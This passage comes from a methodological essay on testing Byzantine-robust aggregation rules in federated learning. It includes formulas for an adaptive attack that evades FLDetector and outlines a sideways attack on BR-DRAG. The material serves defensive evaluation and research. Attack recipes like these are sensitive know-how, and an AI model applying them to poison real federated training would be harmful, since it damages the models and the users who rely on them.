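| Trimmed mean | From FedSGD to FedAvg on MNIST | 96% falls to 81% | 98% falls to 96% |
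| FLDetector | From MNIST to FEMNIST | Misses no compromised client | Misses all of them |
| FLDetector | From an existing attack to an adaptive one, on Fashion-MNIST with FedAvg | Misses no compromised client | Misses all of them |
| FedRecover | From MNIST to CIFAR10 | Ends 1 point below the accuracy without an attack | Ends 19 points below |
| FedRecover | From perfect to faulty detection on FEMNIST | Ends 11 points below | Ends 15 points below |

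The first figure for MNIST is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere reports a fall from 98% to 96% for what seems to be the same test. Fang and colleagues' attack severely damaged models trained on MNIST with Krum, so the dataset is less robust than Khan and colleagues suggest by calling it "intrinsically robust".

Researchers should report how they divided the data among clients, not just that the data were non-IID, because the method of division affects the measured attack impact. In Fang and colleagues' scheme, the clients form one group per class, and each group gets extra examples of its class. Clients in the same group have similar data, so an honest client still has close neighbours. A Dirichlet division gives clients datasets that differ in size and in the number of classes, which Khan and colleagues found closer to real federated data. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack impact was 9 points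 under the most uneven division in Fang and colleagues' scheme and 27 points under the most uneven Dirichlet division.

FedRecover is meant to spare clients the work of retraining, but its original tests left out an important comparison with training from scratch on the honest clients, using the same amount of communication. In one test where clients supplied exact updates in 20% of the rounds, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy, while training from scratch with equal communication reached about 80%.

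### Stating the attacker and the server's resources

González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, describe a software library for testing robust rules. They point out that most published results come from custom code with different assumptions, threat models and measures, so readers can't compare the methods fairly. The classification of attackers shows what a test has to state:

- whether compromised clients change their training data or their updates;
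- whether the attacker can read the shared model, and in which rounds;
- whether the attacker sees the honest clients' data or updates, or has to estimate them;
- whether the attacker knows the aggregation rule and its settings;
- how many clients there are, what fraction the attacker controls, and how often they take part;
- whether compromised clients collude, and whether they can adapt during training.

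If two defences faced attackers that differ on any of these points, the difference in accuracy may come from the attackers.

A fair test must also account for the server's resources. Khan and colleagues classify defences partly by what the server knows. The trimmed mean needs only the clients' updates, while FLTrust also needs a small clean dataset. A comparison between them is fair only if it also shows how well a model trained on the clean data alone would perform.

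Many experiments set the trimmed mean to discard as many values from each end as there are compromised clients, a number a real operator wouldn't know. A better test fixes the number of values to trim in advance and then raises the number of compromised clients past it.

### An attacker who knows the defence

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system except the key. An aggregation rule has no key, and keeping the rule secret protects it poorly because the provider's employees could reveal it.

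Shejwalkar's experiments showed that keeping a defence's rule secret often does little to help the operator. But against one defence, the best attack was more than four times as damaging when the attacker knew the rule. A test without an adaptive attack would have missed that weakness.

Khan and colleagues' attack on FLDetector shows how to design an adaptive attack. In each round, FLDetector predicts every client's update from the client's previous one:

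$$\hat{u}_k^t = u_k^{t-1} + H^t\,(\theta^t-\theta^{t-1})$$

Here $H^t$ estimates how gradients change as the shared model moves. The server records how far each client's actual update is from the prediction and removes the group of clients with the largest average errors over several rounds. The attacker therefore sends

$$u_k^t = \hat{u}_k^t + R\,\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert}$$

where $p$ is a harmful direction and $R$ is the average prediction error across clients. The compromised client's error is then exactly average. Each prediction also starts from the client's last update, so the false part carries over and the attacker can add to it in every round.

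FLDetector missed compromised clients in 30 of the 32 combinations of dataset, training procedure and compromised fraction. With FedSGD on Fashion-MNIST and 20% of clients compromised, it missed 30% of the compromised clients and flagged 62% of the honest ones. Khan and colleagues report only these detection errors for the attack, so it is unclear how much the undetected clients would reduce accuracy.

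Adaptive attacks can be weak too. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences against inputs altered to fool a trained model, even though the designers of those defences had already tried adaptive attacks. Designers usually want their defence to survive, so they may stop looking for a better attack too early.

A simple check is to tune the attack's scale for plain averaging and run it against that rule. If it does little damage there, it is probably too weak to be a good test of a defence. One of Khan and colleagues' results fails this check. They trained a language model on posts by 342,477 Stack Overflow users, drew 50 users per round, and found that Fang and colleagues' attack had no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 2% of users were compromised. But at 2%, the server selects one compromised client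 per round on average, and a single client can move a plain average anywhere.

The attack was presumably not scaled up to exploit a server without a defence. The server in this test used Adam, which would shorten the step after a huge update, but training should then stall because Adam also divides later steps by the size of recent updates.

### Tuning the attacks

Developers usually try several settings of a new defence and keep the best, while running attacks at their published defaults. This imbalance can greatly change the result. In the 2025 benchmark, the A Little Is Enough attack barely affected models trained on CIFAR10 at the scale its formula prescribes.

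González and colleagues include tuned versions of A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation in their library. For each set of honest updates, the library tries a range of scales and keeps the one that moves the server's result furthest from the honest average. This requires running the server's rule, so the tuned versions are rule-aware, unlike the original attacks. Testers should label them as rule-aware.

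The distance from the honest average is easy to compute but doesn't always reflect how much an attack damages the model, as the attacks that keep a constant direction showed. A safer method is to use this search to narrow the range of scales, then choose the one that lowers the shared model's accuracy most after a full training run. The developer should choose the defence's settings before tuning the attacks, because a real attacker can respond to those settings, and should retune the attacks if the settings change.

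### Worst case and mean

A defence may stop one attack and fail against another. González and colleagues give the example of a trimmed mean combined with clipping and nearest-neighbour mixing, with ten honest and two compromised clients and very uneven data. It did well under the tuned version of A Little Is Enough but suffered under the two other attacks. They therefore summarise a rule $F$ by its worst-case maximal accuracy:

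$$W(F) = \min_a \max_t A_{a,F}^t$$

where $A_{a,F}^t$ is the accuracy in round $t$ under attack $a$. The program takes the best round under each attack and reports the lowest of these figures.

The worst-case result measures the defence against an attacker who knows which attack works best, and the mean measures it against one who picks an attack at random. If the defence does well on average but badly in the worst case, it has a specific weakness that a developer might be able to fix.

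"Worst case" here means the worst of the attacks tested. Adding an attack can lower $W(F)$ but never raise it, so a paper that tests two attacks tends to report a higher $W(F)$ than one that tests ten. $W(F)$ uses the best round under each attack, so papers should also report the accuracy at the end of training.

Chance also affects a minimum more than a mean. Suppose five attacks are equally strong and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. If each attack is run once, the lowest of the five results will be about 2.3 points too low on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by using one set of runs to find the worst attack and a fresh set to measure it.

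Overall accuracy can also hide damage to rare classes. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the examples from nine of CIFAR10's ten classes and attacked a trimmed mean. Overall accuracy fell from 68% to 48%, which looks milder than the fall from 71% to 43% on balanced data. But accuracy averaged over the classes fell from 52% to 27%. The model still recognised 64% of the images in the one common class, which dominated the overall figure.

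### Fractions, sampling and data

Testing a defence with only one fraction of compromised clients can't show where it starts to fail. The tests should cover a range of fractions, from what an attacker could plausibly control to beyond the defence's claimed limit.

A test should also vary the number of compromised clients between rounds if the real server samples its clients. If 10% of a large population is compromised and the server draws 50 clients per round, five are compromised on average, but 38% of rounds include more. A trimmed mean that removes five values at each end would therefore often let false values through. To keep the share of rounds with more compromised clients than it can trim at each end below 1%, the server would have to remove ten values at each end, or 40% of all values.

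Sampling also rules out some defences. FLDetector and FedRecover need a history of each client's updates, and Khan and colleagues consider both incompatible with cross-device systems because most clients take part too rarely.

Tests should use data that range from IID to very uneven, including at least one dataset that comes from real separate users, such as FEMNIST. The IID tests show whether a defence fails because of the attacker or because honest clients differ.

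### Baselines

Every rule needs a result without an attack, and every attack needs a result under plain averaging. Together they show what the defence costs and what it gains. Let $c$ be the accuracy that the robust rule loses against averaging when nobody attacks, and $b$ the accuracy it saves under an attack. If an attack occurs with probability $p$, the robust rule gives the higher expected accuracy when

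$$p > \frac{c}{c+b}$$

In the CIFAR10 results of Shejwalkar and colleagues, the coordinate-wise median lowers accuracy by 2.4 points when there is no attack, and Krum lowers it by 39.7. If each defence raised accuracy by 30 points under an attack, the median would be worth using once the probability of an attack exceeded 7%, but Krum only above 57%. An operator who worries more about a rare, severe loss than a small, steady one would accept a lower threshold.

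### Worst-case and realistic tests

Researchers disagree about how powerful the attacker in a test should be. Tests customarily assume that the attacker controls 20 to 50% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute this to an interest in worst-case analysis, which they say leads to conclusions that don't hold for production systems. The argument for worst-case analysis is that a defence shouldn't depend on a guess about the attacker's resources.

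The strongest worst-case result is a proof. If a rule is provably robust when up to a fraction $\alpha$ of clients are compromised, its error stays below a stated limit whatever the compromised clients send, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Unlike an experiment, such a proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

But the limit may be too loose to be useful, since many proofs ignore constant factors. It is usually a limit on the length of a gradient or the distance to the best parameters, and neither translates directly into accuracy. The proof also stops applying when its assumptions fail, as they often do with non-IID data or when the server samples clients.

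A realistic test estimates how much accuracy a particular operator would lose to the attackers it is likely to face. The operator needs to know this before paying for a defence, but the result depends on how well the attacker's resources are estimated, and it goes out of date if fake clients become cheaper. Realistic tests also make it hard to rank defences, because within Shejwalkar and colleagues' limits every robust rule they tested lost at most one percentage point of accuracy.

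Tests with 20% and 0.1% of clients compromised support different conclusions. An attacker with more clients can always let some of them behave honestly, so a rule that withstands the best possible attack from 20% of clients will also withstand one from 0.1%, other things being equal. A rule that withstands 0.1% may still fail at 20%, so neither a success at 0.1% nor a failure at 20% shows how the rule performs at the other fraction. A graph of accuracy against the compromised fraction shows performance at both, and readers can then apply their own estimate of how many clients an attacker could compromise.

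### Two defences from 2026

Two recent papers show how current tests compare with these requirements. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter for servers that already know that a few clients are honest. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes BR-DRAG, which corrects each update towards one that the server computes on clean data.

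| | EnCAgg | BR-DRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 20 or 50, all in every round | 40, of which 10 in each round |
| Compromised fraction | 10% and 60%; 5 to 80% for one attack | 30%; 60% for three simple attacks |
| Data | No non-IID division stated | Dirichlet, parameters 0.1 and 0.5 |
| What the attacker changes | Updates | Updates or labels |
| Attacker knows the rule | In one test | In none |
| Server's extra resource | At least two clients known to be honest | 3,000 clean examples |

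EnCAgg reduces every update to two numbers, its position along the two directions in which the updates vary most. It then groups nearby points, identifies the honest group using the known clients, and averages that group's updates. A small generator adds artificial points at the edge of the group so that it can still include unusual honest updates.

On CIFAR10 with 12 of 20 clients compromised, EnCAgg kept at least 80% accuracy under all three attacks, while plain averaging fell below 17%. But these tests don't show how much of the gain comes from EnCAgg's filter, because the method assumes that the server can already identify two to four of the eight honest clients. The server could simply average the updates from those clients, as EnCAgg itself does when its grouping fails. The tests should have included this simpler method for comparison.

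Zhang and colleagues rightly test EnCAgg against an adaptive attack. The attacker keeps each false update close to an honest one in the two directions that the server checks and changes it in the others. With 60% of clients compromised, accuracy was 94.7% with EnCAgg and 73.1% with plain averaging. The paper doesn't name the dataset for this test, but of the three it uses, only MNIST fits accuracy this high.

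This attack was weak, however. Another attack in the same paper reduced the accuracy of plain averaging on MNIST to 12.7% with the same fraction of compromised clients. The weaker attack may have been limited partly because the server chooses its two directions from all the updates, so a large change shared by all the compromised clients would become one of those directions. The paper doesn't show how close the attack came to this limit.

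It also claims that training converges for any fraction of compromised clients. The proof requires the honest gradients to be large compared with both the spread of the updates and the number of false updates that pass the filter. Honest gradients shrink during training, so this condition is hardest to meet near the end.

BR-DRAG uses a correction whose effect we can calculate. Let $r$ be the server's own update, $u$ a client's update, and $x$ the cosine of the angle between them. The server replaces $u$ with

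$$v = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert}\,u + \lambda r, \qquad \lambda = c\,(1-x)$$

and averages the results. In the attack experiments, $c$ was 0.5. The part of $v$ that points along $r$ then has length

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+x^2)\,\lVert r\rVert$$

which is always at least half the length of $r$. An update that points exactly the opposite way ($x=-1$) becomes $r$ itself, so the rule turns a perfectly reversed update into a helpful one.

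The formula also explains why the tests with 60% of clients compromised were easy for BR-DRAG. Those tests used noise, sign flipping and label flipping. The "noise" attack multiplied a client's honest update by a random number. Because BR-DRAG ignores an update's length, only the sign of that number mattered, and the attack amounted to flipping the update's sign about half the time.

Xiao and colleagues also tested Min-Max and Min-Sum, at 30%, and call them adaptive. Both attacks use the distances between honest updates, which BR-DRAG doesn't check. An attacker who knew the rule would push sideways. The part of $v$ at right angles to $r$ has length

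$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+x)\sqrt{1-x^2}\,\lVert r\rVert$$

which is greatest, at $0.65\lVert r\rVert$, when $u$ lies at 60 degrees to $r$. The attacker could aim precisely, since the server sends $r$ to every selected client. If 30% of the clients in each round pushed in the same sideways direction, they would shift the average by about $0.19\lVert r\rVert$ every time. Only an experiment could show how much accuracy this would cost, but PoisonedFL did great damage by keeping a constant direction.

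BR-DRAG also has a proof that allows any fraction of compromised clients. The proof's conditions on $c$ depend on the share of compromised clients in the round and the angle between their updates and $r$. A server can't observe either, and the experiments used a fixed $c$.

The comparison also lacks a model trained only on the server's clean data. CIFAR10's 50,000 training images are divided among 40 clients, so an average client has 1,250 images, while the server has 3,000. Much of BR-DRAG's accuracy at 60% could therefore come from the server's own data.

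Neither paper tests fake clients whose updates keep a constant direction, compromised clients that can't communicate, or attacks in which fewer than 5% of clients are malicious. EnCAgg's tests also leave out data poisoning and client sampling.

### A test plan for a variant of the trimmed mean

Suppose a developer proposes a trimmed mean that removes more values in rounds when the updates are more spread out. An attacker who knows this could keep the false values close to the honest ones, so that the server trims little, and push each parameter in the same direction throughout training.

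The developer should test the variant, the ordinary trimmed mean and plain averaging in a simulated cross-device system. The simulation needs at least 10,000 clients, since 0.01% of 10,000 is one client, and the server should draw 50 clients per round. A second, cross-silo test with ten clients could start with one compromised client and go up to four. Both tests should use FedAvg, with IID and non-IID data.

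Running every combination of seven attackers, four compromised fractions, two ways of dividing the data and three rules five times would take 840 training runs per dataset. Running each combination once, then repeating only the worst attack in each setting five more times, would take 288 and also avoid the bias in the minimum. The compromised fractions in the table apply to the cross-device test.

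| Attacker | Honest updates | Rule | Attacks to run | Compromised fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | None | 0% |
| Changes data only | Not used | Known | Static and dynamic label flipping, with the amount of data tuned up to the server's cap | 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% |
| Fake clients without data | Not used | Unknown | MPAF and PoisonedFL | 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% |
| Compromised clients that can't communicate | Not used | Unknown | XFED and scaled sign flipping | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 20% |
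| Colluding clients | Estimated | Unknown | A Little Is Enough, Min-Max and Min-Sum, tuned on the ordinary trimmed mean | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 20% |
| Colluding clients | Seen | Unknown | The same three attacks, tuned the same way | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 20% |
| Colluding clients | Estimated | Known | PGA and the 2021 attack, tuned on a copy of the variant | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 20% |
| Colluding clients | Seen | Known | The new attack on the variant's choice of how much to trim, and the strongest attack from the rows above | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 20% |
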